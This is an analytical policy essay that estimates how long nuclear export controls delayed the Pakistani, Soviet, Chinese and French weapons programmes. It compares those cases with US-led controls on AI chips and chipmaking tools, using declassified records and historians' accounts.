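# How many years of delay nuclear supply controls bought, compared with controls on AI chips

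## What does it mean to say that a control bought years of delay?

Export controls are government rules that forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. Since the 1970s governments have used them to make it harder for other states to build nuclear weapons. Since 2018 the United States, joined in part by the Netherlands and Japan, has used them to hold back China's production of advanced chips and, through the chips, its artificial intelligence. Both are supply-side controls, which deny a state the goods, materials or knowledge it needs but do not directly affect whether it wants the weapon or technology. Defenders of such controls usually claim that they buy time, and rarely that they will work forever. Estimating how many years the controls bought requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them.

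### Bomb material and the goods it takes

Making the explosive material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One route is enrichment, which takes natural uranium, about 0.7 per cent of which is the isotope uranium-235, and raises that share to the very high levels used in weapons. The other route is to irradiate uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

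The enrichment technology that matters most here is the gas centrifuge, which spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A hollow cylinder of uranium hexafluoride gas spins at great speed, and the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate closer to the wall. One machine achieves very little, so operators pass the gas through 30 to 40 stages to reach weapon-grade levels, even with early designs, and run many machines side by side in each stage to get a useful quantity. In practice, output rises with something close to the square of the rotor wall's speed. The upper limit on that speed is roughly $\sqrt{\sigma/\rho}$, where $\sigma$ is the tensile strength of the rotor material and $\rho$ its density, so output per metre of rotor grows about in proportion to the material's strength-to-weight ratio. A supplier who withholds a special steel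 or a carbon fibre can therefore seriously impair a centrifuge programme.

Enrichment has generally needed more foreign help than plutonium separation, as *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001) concluded from the case histories. In the late 1980s, for example, the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge team knew that Iraqi workshops could not make the parts accurately enough, so they set out to buy finished components for 50 centrifuges, equipment for their own factory, and raw materials and parts for a few thousand more machines.

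The pattern has exceptions. The Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's technical advisory body, noted in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that South Africa devised an enrichment method that relied less on imports, and that Pakistan had to abandon its plutonium effort when outside assistance ended. A plutonium programme also needs a reactor before it has any plutonium to separate, and in the 1950s and 1960s France supplied Israel with both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which does the separation. In practice, the form of a state's purchases may matter more than the amount. A government can cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant, which is a single large and conspicuous deal, whereas a buyer can assemble a centrifuge plant through thousands of small orders, many of them for goods that ordinary factories also use.

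### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used Canadian and American technology, led the main exporting states to start meeting in London the following year. They agreed guidelines by September 1977, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, published them in February 1978. The guidelines centred on a "trigger list" of specifically nuclear goods, such as reactors and reprocessing plants, that members would export only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection. Members also promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They reached no agreement on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, mainly blames France, which refused to make inspection of all of a buyer's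 nuclear facilities a condition of sale, but also the Carter administration's preoccupation with reprocessing. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme revived the group. At Warsaw in spring 1992, members adopted the condition that France had blocked and a separate set of guidelines for dual-use exports (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*).

The fourteen-year gap matters for every estimate of delay from that period. When Pakistan tried to buy items such as the inverters that drive centrifuges, no common list covered them, and the obstacles it faced were varying national rules and diplomatic pressure. Claims about delay in the 1980s are therefore mostly about the effects of those rules and that pressure.

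### An AI chip and the firms behind it

An AI chip starts as a design. The American firms Nvidia and AMD lead in chip design, and Huawei designs China's best-known alternative, the Ascend series. Nearly all designers depend on specialised software that comes mostly from American companies. A foundry then prints the design onto silicon wafers; TSMC of Taiwan does this for most of the world's advanced AI processors. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other tools then etch or deposit material along the pattern, and the foundry repeats the process for dozens of layers.

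Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV) of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML of the Netherlands is their only commercial supplier. The previous generation, immersion DUV, shines deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through water. It can produce finer lines by printing a layer in several passes, though not as fine as EUV's. The industry names its generations of chipmaking technology, or process nodes, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), but these numbers no longer match any physical length on the chip.

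The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all HBM. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory together on one base. TSMC leads in this step too.

No single government controls the AI chip supply chain. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of key chokepoints and concludes that American controls depend on what those governments are able and willing to do. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, says that the United States can act decisively on processor fabrication but has little direct leverage over memory and packaging. That claim is in some tension with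 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), which reports that Washington placed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging tools in December 2024, and that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Huawei's chips.

### The chip rules since 2018

The first important denial came in 2018 and 2019, when Washington pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an EUV lithography machine to China, and the Dutch withheld the licence. The United States also put Huawei and other firms on its Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American goods only under licence, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. Broader rules in October 2022 restricted the whole country's access to advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and required Americans to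 get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce processors at 16 nm or below. In 2023 the US government tightened the chip thresholds after Nvidia had designed products to fall just under them, and the Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences for more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The December 2024 rules added memory, packaging tools and 140 more entities. Since then the government has listed more entities but has also allowed Nvidia to sell some of its better chips to China, including the H200, whose approval President Trump announced in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). On 2 April 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten the equipment rules again and bring the Dutch and Japanese rules into line with them, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making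 Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

### Delay and lag

Delay is how much later a state reached a capability under controls than it would have without them. Lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches a given level of capability, whatever the reason. We can look up a lag but not a delay, because the date on which the state would have reached the capability without controls is hypothetical.

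Suppose Northland opens its first enrichment plant in 1990, and Southland opens one in 2000 after suppliers have refused for years to sell it the right steel. Southland also started its programme late, had few trained engineers and spent little, so even with free access to the steel it would not have opened the plant until 1998. The controls therefore delayed the plant by two years. The other eight years of Southland's lag behind Northland had other causes.

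Unlike the ten-year lag, the two-year delay depends on the counterfactual date. If a historian moves that date from 1998 to 1999, the delay halves to one year and the lag doesn't change. Most real estimates are uncertain by far more than a year in either direction.

Now add a complication. Southland reacted to the refusal: it doubled the budget and built its own steel mill. Had it carried on with its original effort, and still without foreign steel, the plant would have opened only in 2001. The gross delay, which is what the denial would have cost a passive target, is three years (1998 to 2001). The speed-up that the denial itself provoked is one year (2001 back to 2000). Net delay is gross delay minus speed-up:

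$$(2001 - 1998) - (2001 - 2000) = 2$$

The hypothetical 2001 date cancels out, leaving the actual date minus the date without controls, so net delay is the same as delay as defined above. The distinction between gross and net delay still matters because someone who reasons from blocked shipments ("it took them three years to replace that steel") is estimating gross delay, and will overstate the effect of the controls if the target worked harder in response. Net delay can, in principle, even be negative.

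CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* contends that the controls have mainly sped up China's adoption of its own equipment. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the rules tightened, despite state support since 2014; their share then rose from 25 per cent to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This is decent evidence that the controls provoked a domestic effort, but not yet that the effort has gained China any years, because market share doesn't measure how soon China will reach a given capability. According to the same analysis, the gains probably reflect sales for older nodes, and the equipment controls have, in the near term, limited China's ability to go beyond 7 nm.

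Denying a country one component delays its weapons programme only if everything else is ready before the component arrives. Iraq began its illicit work on highly enriched uranium in 1981 but, by Albright's account, decided only in 1987 to build the facilities that would turn it into weapons. Denying Iraq bomb-making furnaces in 1984 would therefore probably not have delayed its programme.

### Cost, quantity and prevention

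A control can affect a programme without delaying it. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, said in 1999 that front companies abroad bought equipment for it and added commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. If the goods arrived when the engineers needed them, the control made them more expensive but didn't delay the programme.

Controls can also limit how many weapons a country builds without changing when it builds the first. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a buyer may find a few items through back doors but not the numbers it needs, and may then lack the spare parts and technical service to keep them running. Its example is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and might conceivably have built dozens if suppliers had sold it whatever it asked for, though its first bomb could have come on the same date. The distinction between delay and quantity matters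 more for AI than for bombs, because the number of chips largely determines how much computing power a country has.

Prevention means that the capability never arrives. Controls seldom achieve this alone, but a delay can become prevention if something else ends the programme in the meantime. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that denial had probably slowed the Argentine and Brazilian programmes until both countries were ready to accept international restraints. Such programmes have no completion date, so putting the delay in years means guessing both when they would have finished without controls and when they would have finished with controls if they had continued.

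### What the Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994

That report still makes a measured case for supply controls. It argues that they are unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run, but that they make weapons harder and more expensive to build and so may give policymakers time to use other measures. Controls had a better chance of working against nuclear weapons than against chemical or biological ones, because weapon-usable material is so difficult and expensive to produce. How well they work depends on the sophistication of the weapon, the target's industrial level, how widely available the goods are, how many suppliers cooperate and how well each enforces its rules.

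On this view, a delay's value depends on what happens during it. The report suggests that without export controls, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A delay of a year or two that keeps a country from having nuclear weapons when a war starts may matter more than a ten-year delay in peacetime.

The same chapter calls the cost and delay that controls impose "probably impossible to quantify, or even to estimate qualitatively". This is hard to reconcile with its confident claim that the time bought may make a crucial difference, and its Iraqi and South African examples are conjectures, not measurements. Still, the warning is fair, and it applies to anyone who puts a number on a delay, including those with better records than Congress had in 1994.

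### Where the numbers come from

The figures people quote for delay rest on three kinds of evidence. The first is estimates by current or former officials. These officials may have seen intelligence and shipping records that nobody else has, but they often worked on the policy. They also tend to reason from blocked shipments, so their estimates are usually of gross delay.

The second kind compares programmes, setting states that faced strict controls beside states that did not, or earlier decades beside later ones. This comes closest to showing what would have happened without the controls, though the programmes also differ in money, skill and political will. Even the completion dates can be uncertain, because a centrifuge plant can be hard to detect. It draws about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a catering business, and Wood and colleagues note that Iran's programme had run in secret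 for more than 15 years before it became public in 2002.

Forecasts are the third kind, and estimates for chips rely heavily on them. An analyst predicts when China will reach a given level of capability under the controls and when it would have done so without them. Analysts will eventually be able to check the first prediction against what happened, but not the second.

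## How long did export denial delay Pakistan's enrichment programme?

Between November 1978 and August 1981, the United States and Britain tried to slow Pakistan's centrifuge programme by persuading other governments to block their firms' sales to it. At the end of that period, an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) reported that the effort had delayed the programme by about two years. This estimate is easier to check than most estimates of delay, because the US and Britain have since declassified many of their papers and the dates of Pakistan's progress are roughly known.

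### The Emerson inverters

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's leader, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after Pakistan had lost a war with India. His government first tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that American intelligence agencies assumed for years that a Pakistani bomb would use plutonium. Henderson (2006), in *Assessing the Iranian Nuclear Threat with Reference to Pakistan's Experience*, dates the enrichment project to 1976, when A. Q. Khan brought home centrifuge plans he had stolen while working at a Dutch-British-German enrichment facility in the Netherlands. As late as April 1978, the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away", in a study that seems not to have considered centrifuges.

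The British knew more by then, because a manufacturer had come to them. Inverters supply the high-frequency current that centrifuge motors need, and the frequency sets the centrifuge's speed. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig 2014) reconstructs the episode from British files. The Swindon subsidiary of the American firm Emerson Electric had sent small shipments of inverters to Pakistan in 1977. In March 1978 its managing director told the Department of Energy about a much larger enquiry, worth £2 million, from an agent acting for the Pakistani government. The specification resembled that of the inverters in Britain's own enrichment plant at Capenhurst. Pakistan claimed the inverters were for a textile mill, but a British diplomat in Islamabad knew the factory and pointed out that it could not spin cloth.

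Even so, Britain took seven months to act. Its export rules did not cover inverters, the economy was weak, and Emerson warned that a ban would hurt its workers. When the Foreign Office consulted Washington, Joseph Nye, then a State Department official, questioned the quality of the intelligence. The diplomat in Islamabad also had doubts about a ban, which he thought might simply teach Pakistan to buy more secretly. In September the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, decided that exporters would have to bear the cost, and on 26 October Britain began asking other suppliers to control inverters too.

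By then Britain had halted one sale through an intermediary, but the earlier inverters were already in Pakistan. A paper in the British files, summarised as *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113*, seems to set out Emerson's case against cancelling the order. It argued that Pakistan had similar inverters from a previous contract, engineers trained to maintain them and comprehensive design information, so an ordinary electronics manufacturer could make more. Emerson had an obvious interest in saying this, but Pakistan did soon learn to copy and manufacture the inverters, according to the National Security Archive.

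### Three hundred requests

The American campaign began on 4 November 1978 with a message to twelve governments. The message was mainly about the French reprocessing plant, which France had cancelled that summer and Pakistan hoped to finish alone, but it also mentioned the inverters. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* recounts that most of the governments promised to act accordingly. Sweden worried about how to restrict goods that, like inverters, were not on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", though Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment there.

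British officials at first found the replies generally encouraging, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023), but they were less pleased by the following summer. In a letter of 24 August 1979, summarised in *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023), the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd noted that hardly any country except the United States had adopted Britain's controls on centrifuge-related goods. He still thought it important to delay Pakistan, to allow time for a political solution, and he was willing to control a few more items, such as mass spectrometers and corrosion-resistant pressure gauges. But although Britain had started the campaign, he was reluctant to restrict goods with general industrial uses unless other big suppliers did the same. These goods included high-strength aluminium and maraging steel, which are used to make centrifuge rotors.

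In place of general rules, the United States relied on intervening in particular sales. It sent about 300 demarches, or formal diplomatic requests, in three years, most of them to Western Europe. Intelligence agencies would learn of a Pakistani order, ACDA and the State Department would draft a request based on that intelligence, and the other government would, if it agreed, stop the shipment. In August 1981 Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, listed the main successes:

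- Between February and April 1979 American information allowed France to stop the firm Calorstat from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that Pakistan had ordered. Bellows are flexible joints that connect the tubes of a rotor. The other 1,000 had already gone through.
- West Germany took further steps to control inverters after several approaches in 1979, and in April 1980 agreed not to export zirconium tubes or tritium targets.
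- Norway rejected Pakistani requests for zirconium manufacturing equipment by November 1980.
- Switzerland had recently seized about 500 centrifuge rotors as they were about to leave for Pakistan through Frankfurt. They were the first instalment of an order for about 6,500.

### How blocked parts were meant to cost time

The campaign aimed to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers, managers and skilled technicians, though Williamson didn't claim that it could stop Pakistan. If Pakistan couldn't buy a part made to its specification, these people would have to make it instead of doing other work. Pakistan also had to buy through increasingly elaborate chains of cover organisations in Europe, Canada and the Middle East, which slowed deliveries and raised prices. The report estimated that the cumulative effect on enrichment was "a delay of approximately two years".

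Refusing to sell a part can plausibly delay a programme while its engineers learn to make it, but once they can, the refusal no longer matters. A sample to copy makes learning easier. Pakistan had Emerson's inverters, and the 1,000 French bellows could have served the same purpose. The late arrival of inverters for the full plant also made little difference if the engineers were still struggling to keep their centrifuges from crashing. They did have that problem, because Khan's stolen plans lacked the Dutch designs for preventing excessive vibration and his team had to find its own solution.

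### How far to trust the two years

Williamson's agency, ACDA, was assessing its own work. A working group of the US government's Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau for the report, but ACDA wrote it instead because, according to the covering memo, "ACDA initiated nearly all the diplomatic actions". The report gives no calculation for the two years and no date by which Pakistan would otherwise have finished. The estimate is based on blocked goods, so it is probably closer to gross delay than net delay.

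The report's candour about failure counts in its favour. It says the delay to reprocessing was harder to assess and probably smaller, and that controls had not seriously impeded the plant that made uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges. An official who only wanted to impress the intelligence agencies would probably have claimed more. Williamson also had access to daily intelligence on Pakistani purchases, much of which outsiders still can't see.

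The timing is harder to defend. Williamson was writing 33 months after the first American request. If Pakistan had already lost two years by then, its engineers had made only as much progress as they would otherwise have made in nine months. That's hard to believe, because by Henderson's account the main enrichment plant at Kahuta began operating during that period. More likely Williamson meant that the expected completion date had slipped by two years, in which case the figure is partly a forecast. The Swiss seizure, for example, had only just happened, so any delay it caused was still to come.

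The CIA was much less hopeful when the campaign began. In December 1978 it warned that the best efforts to thwart Pakistan's purchasing had not been enough. A month later it thought that Pakistan might already have the main missing components for a centrifuge plant, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme. These warnings predate nearly all of the demarches, so they don't refute Williamson. They also look too gloomy about Pakistan's supply of components. Pakistan was still trying to get thousands of bellows from France in early 1979 and thousands of finished rotors from Switzerland in 1981, which suggests that it could not yet make enough of either.

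An order for 6,500 rotors, placed when the plant was already running, was probably meant to expand it. Blocking that order might have limited how much bomb material Pakistan could make each year without delaying its first bomb. Williamson's report does not separate the two effects.

### What the dates allow

By 1978 Khan's team had enriched some uranium to 3 per cent at small sites near Islamabad, according to Henderson. Controls that other suppliers adopted from November 1978 can't have done much to delay that, but they could have delayed the later steps of producing enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for a bomb and building a device.

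Khan claimed that he could produce enough HEU for one bomb by 1982, and that Pakistan could have exploded a device at three days' notice by August 1984. He had reasons to boast, but other evidence gives similar dates. The National Security Archive, drawing on a later book by David Albright, says that Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon by 1983 and spent the next two years testing a device without its nuclear explosive charge.

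| Milestone | Date reached | Years from 1976 | Two years as a share | Implied date without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU for one bomb (Khan's claim) | 1982 | 6 | 33% | 1980 |
| HEU for one bomb (Albright's date) | 1983 | 7 | 29% | 1981 |
| Device ready at short notice (Khan's claim) | 1984 | 8 | 25% | 1982 |

So the campaign would account for between a quarter and a third of the enrichment programme's length, or about a fifth counting from Bhutto's decision in 1972. Either would be a substantial effect from diplomatic messages and a few seized shipments. Even so, the programme was quick for one begun in the 1970s.

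The implied dates in the last column are the weak point of these estimates. Khan's dating implies that, without interference, Pakistan would have had enough HEU for a bomb in 1980, roughly when Kahuta started operating. Even with every part it ordered, Pakistan would have needed time to get thousands of fragile machines running together and then to accumulate the HEU. Albright's date is easier to reconcile with a two-year delay, though it still requires a very fast programme.

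In January 1979 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan would have enough HEU to test a weapon by 1983, and thought 1984 "more likely". The analysts expected export controls to have only a marginal effect, so their estimate was close to a forecast of the programme with little interference. If the demarches had then delayed Pakistan by two more years, the HEU should have arrived in 1985 or 1986. It arrived in 1982 or 1983, which was on time or early by the 1979 estimate.

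This counts against the two-year figure, though not decisively. The same agencies had missed the centrifuge programme altogether until 1978 and had a low opinion of Pakistani engineering, so the forecast may simply have been too slow. In that case an unhindered Pakistan might have finished in 1981, and Williamson could be right after all. My reading of the evidence would be different if there were a good independent estimate of how fast Pakistan could have gone, but 

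neither Williamson's report nor the CIA's warnings supply one. Two years is best treated as the upper end of a range. A delay of several months to a year would fit the dates more comfortably, and the record does not rule out a delay close to zero.

Historians have not settled on a better number. The commentary published with Williamson's report attributes the two-year estimate to ACDA without endorsing it, and calls the British approach on inverters "too little, too late" (Wilson Center). Craig gives no figure for the delay in his conclusion. He considers action against the purchasing network the most promising part of the effort, but thinks reluctant supplier countries, especially West Germany and Switzerland, weakened it. He also thinks the enrichment project was well on the way to success by the mid-1980s.

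### Chinese help

The campaign mainly targeted Western European firms, but Pakistan also had help from China. In November 1978 the State Department told the British that it did not believe China would assist a Pakistani nuclear weapon. Press reports in 2009 dated the start of Chinese nuclear assistance to 1976. If they are right, the department was seriously mistaken. Henderson says that in early 1984 China gave Khan the design of a missile-capable bomb and enough HEU for two weapons.

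If that date is right, the gift came after Pakistan could make its own HEU, so it can't explain why enrichment finished when it did, but it does matter for the date of the first weapon. A proven design would have saved Pakistan's bomb designers work, and Khan's claim of a device ready at short notice dates from only a few months later. With the Chinese HEU, Pakistan also no longer needed Kahuta's output for its first two bombs. A two-year delay in enrichment could therefore have become a much shorter delay in getting a bomb, or none. Williamson's figure covers only enrichment, so quoting it as a delay to the bomb overstates the report's finding.

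### After the invasion of Afghanistan

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over the enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's cooperation. By April 1980, according to the CIA, officials in Islamabad believed the United States had become reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability. In 1981 the Reagan administration put together a five-year, $3.2 billion aid package for Pakistan.

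The export campaign, including the demarches, continued after the invasion. The Norwegian refusal and the Swiss seizure both came later, and in June 1982 a State Department official was still compiling summaries of demarches on attempted purchases (Jones 1982). The United States did relax its pressure on Pakistan itself, but that pressure had begun to weaken before the invasion. By mid-1979, according to the conference paper *Maintain Impediments*, the Carter administration was settling on a policy under which only a nuclear test would bring a tough response.

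This affected how useful the delay was. Hurd had wanted time for a political solution, and the American ambassador in Islamabad had warned in March 1979 that supplier controls without sanctions would only "buy time". That year the United States explored a settlement in which India and Pakistan would jointly undertake not to develop nuclear weapons, but the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, was not interested. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States had a strong reason not to press Pakistan on the issue. In June 1983 a State Department memo reported "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) later revealed, but American aid continued until 1990.

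Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, fourteen years after Khan says it could have. Henderson attributes that restraint partly to concern about relations with the United States, which had nothing to do with a shortage of parts.

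## What delays are claimed for other nuclear programmes?

Williamson's two-year figure for Pakistan is unusual because an official with access to the intelligence estimated the effect of export denial itself. Nobody seems to have done the same for the six programmes below. People usually quote forecasts of when a country would get the bomb, or estimates of how much time outside help saved. Neither is a delay in the sense used here, though the dates sometimes allow a rough upper limit on that delay.

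### The Soviet Union: buying up the uranium

The first serious attempt to control nuclear supplies began before anyone had tested a bomb. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, to buy uranium and thorium ore and the rights to mine it. According to the Nuclear Museum, this was partly to deny ore to the Soviet Union and other countries, and the project hid the spending from Congress by passing tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts the total at $37.5 million by 1947, and the Trust's 1944 purchases from the Belgian Congo at about 1,560 tonnes of ore.

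In December 1945 Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. Of the large, lower-grade deposits that firms could soon develop, the British Empire held 60 per cent and Sweden the rest. Of the poor deposits that might matter in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the Trust's group held only 35 per cent, and Russia and Argentina held the other 65 per cent. Groves acknowledged that complete control was impossible.

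Groves wrote in his letter that Russian ore was far inferior and that Russia could probably not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". This argument would lead to a long estimate of the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb. Historians usually credit Groves with a forecast of about twenty years, but the letter doesn't include that number.

Stalin's government was willing to disregard the cost of mining poor ore. Ore makes up a small part of the cost of a bomb, so a state that badly wants one can afford to mine very poor rock, and after August 1945 the Soviet project had first claim on the country's people, materials and money. Soviet scientists had also been prospecting for radioactive minerals since early in the century, and Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021) traces the uranium supply back to a radium mine in Central Asia. The Soviet Union tested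 its first bomb on 29 August 1949, which, according to Houghton, shocked the American intelligence establishment. A forecast that the bomb would take twenty years from 1945 was therefore sixteen years too long.

The denial may still have had an effect despite the bad forecast, because uranium was scarce. Igor Kurchatov, who became the Soviet project's scientific director in 1942, had very little uranium and few working cyclotrons during the war, according to The New York Review of Books. Around the end of the war, the Soviet Union acquired a significant amount of German uranium. By the Soviets' own admission, this saved them at least a year, a figure usually traced to the historian David Holloway.

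If extra uranium saved a year, then the shortage was holding the project back, and without the German stock the first test would probably have come in 1950 or later. But the Soviet Union avoided that delay, so we can't use it to measure how much the remaining shortage slowed the project. The Trust also didn't cause all of the shortage, because Kurchatov was already short of uranium before the Trust existed. We can only guess whether Belgium would have sold Congolese ore to Stalin if there had been no Trust.

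The dates allow a crude upper limit on the delay caused by the Soviet uranium shortage. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to July 1945. The Soviet effort became a crash programme only after Hiroshima, so if it had gone as fast as the American one, it would have tested a bomb in about August 1948. On that assumption, all the obstacles together, including the uranium shortage, delayed the Soviet test by about a year.

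The Soviet project arguably should have been faster than the American one, since its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had intelligence about how to build it. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut months or even years off the programme. If an unhindered Soviet project could have finished in two years, the upper limit on the delay rises to about two years. A much longer delay is hard to justify, and the Trust must have caused only part of the total.

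### China: the loss of Soviet help

The Soviet Union supplied China with 156 major industrial projects during the 1950s, complete with factories, blueprints and trained engineers. It withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, as the two countries' alliance broke down, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jacques Hymans (2013) points out that China's first nuclear test came nine years after the project began and three years ahead of its original target date. He gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and let scientists make the scientific decisions, which was unusual under Mao.

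There is no good estimate of how long the Soviet withdrawal delayed China. The project finished ahead of schedule, but the withdrawal may still have delayed it, since Nie's team might have finished in 1962 or 1963 with continued Soviet help. In mid-1963, American analysts came close to the right date when they judged early 1964 possible and late 1964 or beyond more likely. But Soviet help had already stopped by then, so their forecast doesn't show when a better-supplied programme would have finished.

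The end of Soviet help can't have delayed China's bomb by more than four or five years, because China had no bomb when the help ended and tested one in 1964. The delay was probably much shorter. China would still have had plenty of work to do with Soviet engineers there, and it had already received years of industrial help by 1960, so it lost only the help still to come.

Some people think the American embargo of 1950 sped up China's nuclear programme, which would make its net delay negative. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in a 2026 essay that the embargo pushed China towards the Soviet Union, whose help gave it enough of a foundation to continue alone after 1960.

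I don't find this very convincing

China had already signed its alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, before the Korean War and the embargo, so much of the Soviet help might have come anyway.

Hymans's account of the Chinese case also implies that two or three more years of delay before 1966 could have turned into more than a decade. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution that year, and it sent many of the country's leading nuclear scientists and engineers to do farm work. Hymans argues that if Nie had merely met his original deadline, China would have had no bomb in 1966 and probably still none ten years later. This is speculative, but the Cultural Revolution did stall China's nuclear submarine project, which was under way at the same time.

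### France: large computers for weapons design

France is the only one of these cases in which the supplier withheld computing power. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) committed the United States to opposing new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control, including France's. France had tested a fission bomb in 1960 but had not yet built a hydrogen bomb.

US Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered two kinds of French request in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*. He favoured supplying the 63 kilograms of uranium-235 that France wanted under a 1959 agreement, because a refusal would cause "only minor technical inconvenience" but a lot of political trouble. He was undecided about two computer sales, and thought the main issue was whether blocking them would inhibit the French programme enough to justify interfering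 with trade. That is the right question, but he doesn't estimate the delay in months or years.

In May 1965, Washington refused an export licence for the sale of a computer to the French atomic energy commission (CEA), according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013). The CEA was interested in the large machines that Control Data and IBM had announced in 1964. A compromise in October 1966 allowed the CEA's civil side to buy American computers, and it acquired a Control Data 6600 a year later. The ban remained for the CEA's military applications division (DAM), which designed the weapons.

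France took eight and a half years to get from its first fission test to its first thermonuclear test, in August 1968. Britain took four years and seven months, the Soviet Union four years and China less than three. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, mostly blame the French government for the delay. Pierre Billaud, who ran the DAM's design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, says the defence ministry steadfastly refused to pay for thermonuclear research because it was worried about the cost and wanted fission warheads first. In 1962 President de Gaulle was fairly relaxed about waiting until 1970. He changed his mind when he realised that China might develop a hydrogen bomb before France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968.

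The designers then knew which fuel to use, lithium deuteride, but not how to make it burn efficiently. Billaud concluded that they had to compress it strongly before heating it. In April 1967, about fifteen months after de Gaulle's demand, Billaud's colleague Michel Carayol worked out that X-rays from a separate fission explosion could do the compressing. The DAM's managers largely ignored the design until September, when a British scientist, William Cook, passed on information that confirmed it. Billaud estimates that Cook's information saved one or two months. This is the only estimate of time gained or lost in the account, and it doesn't concern computers.

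Computing still played some part. Limeil already had an IBM Stretch, a powerful American machine, and its staff competed for time on it. In June 1965, a month after the licence refusal, the head of the fusion branch wanted all the available computing power for a new simulation code. Billaud thought the problem was conceptual and eventually removed him. But the breakthrough began when an engineer, Joseph Crozier, noticed an effect in a computer run that he couldn't explain. His colleagues realised that radiation was compressing the material. With a faster machine, somebody might have noticed this earlier. Billaud was a party to the quarrel, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether more computing would have helped.

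Even so, the refusal can't have caused much delay. The CEA's civil side received its Control Data machine a year after the compromise. If the DAM had obtained its licence in May 1965 and also waited a year, it would have had the computer in about May 1966, eleven months before Carayol's idea. So the extra computing could have brought the idea forward by eleven months at most, and perhaps saved a little more time in the detailed design that followed. I think the most likely delay is between zero and a few months.

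The ban was still in force after France had developed the hydrogen bomb. In 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that officials were still resisting the sale of a newer computer, the Control Data 7600, because the 1964 policy and the 1966 compromise both forbade it. By then the White House was helping the French with missiles and nuclear safety, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes.

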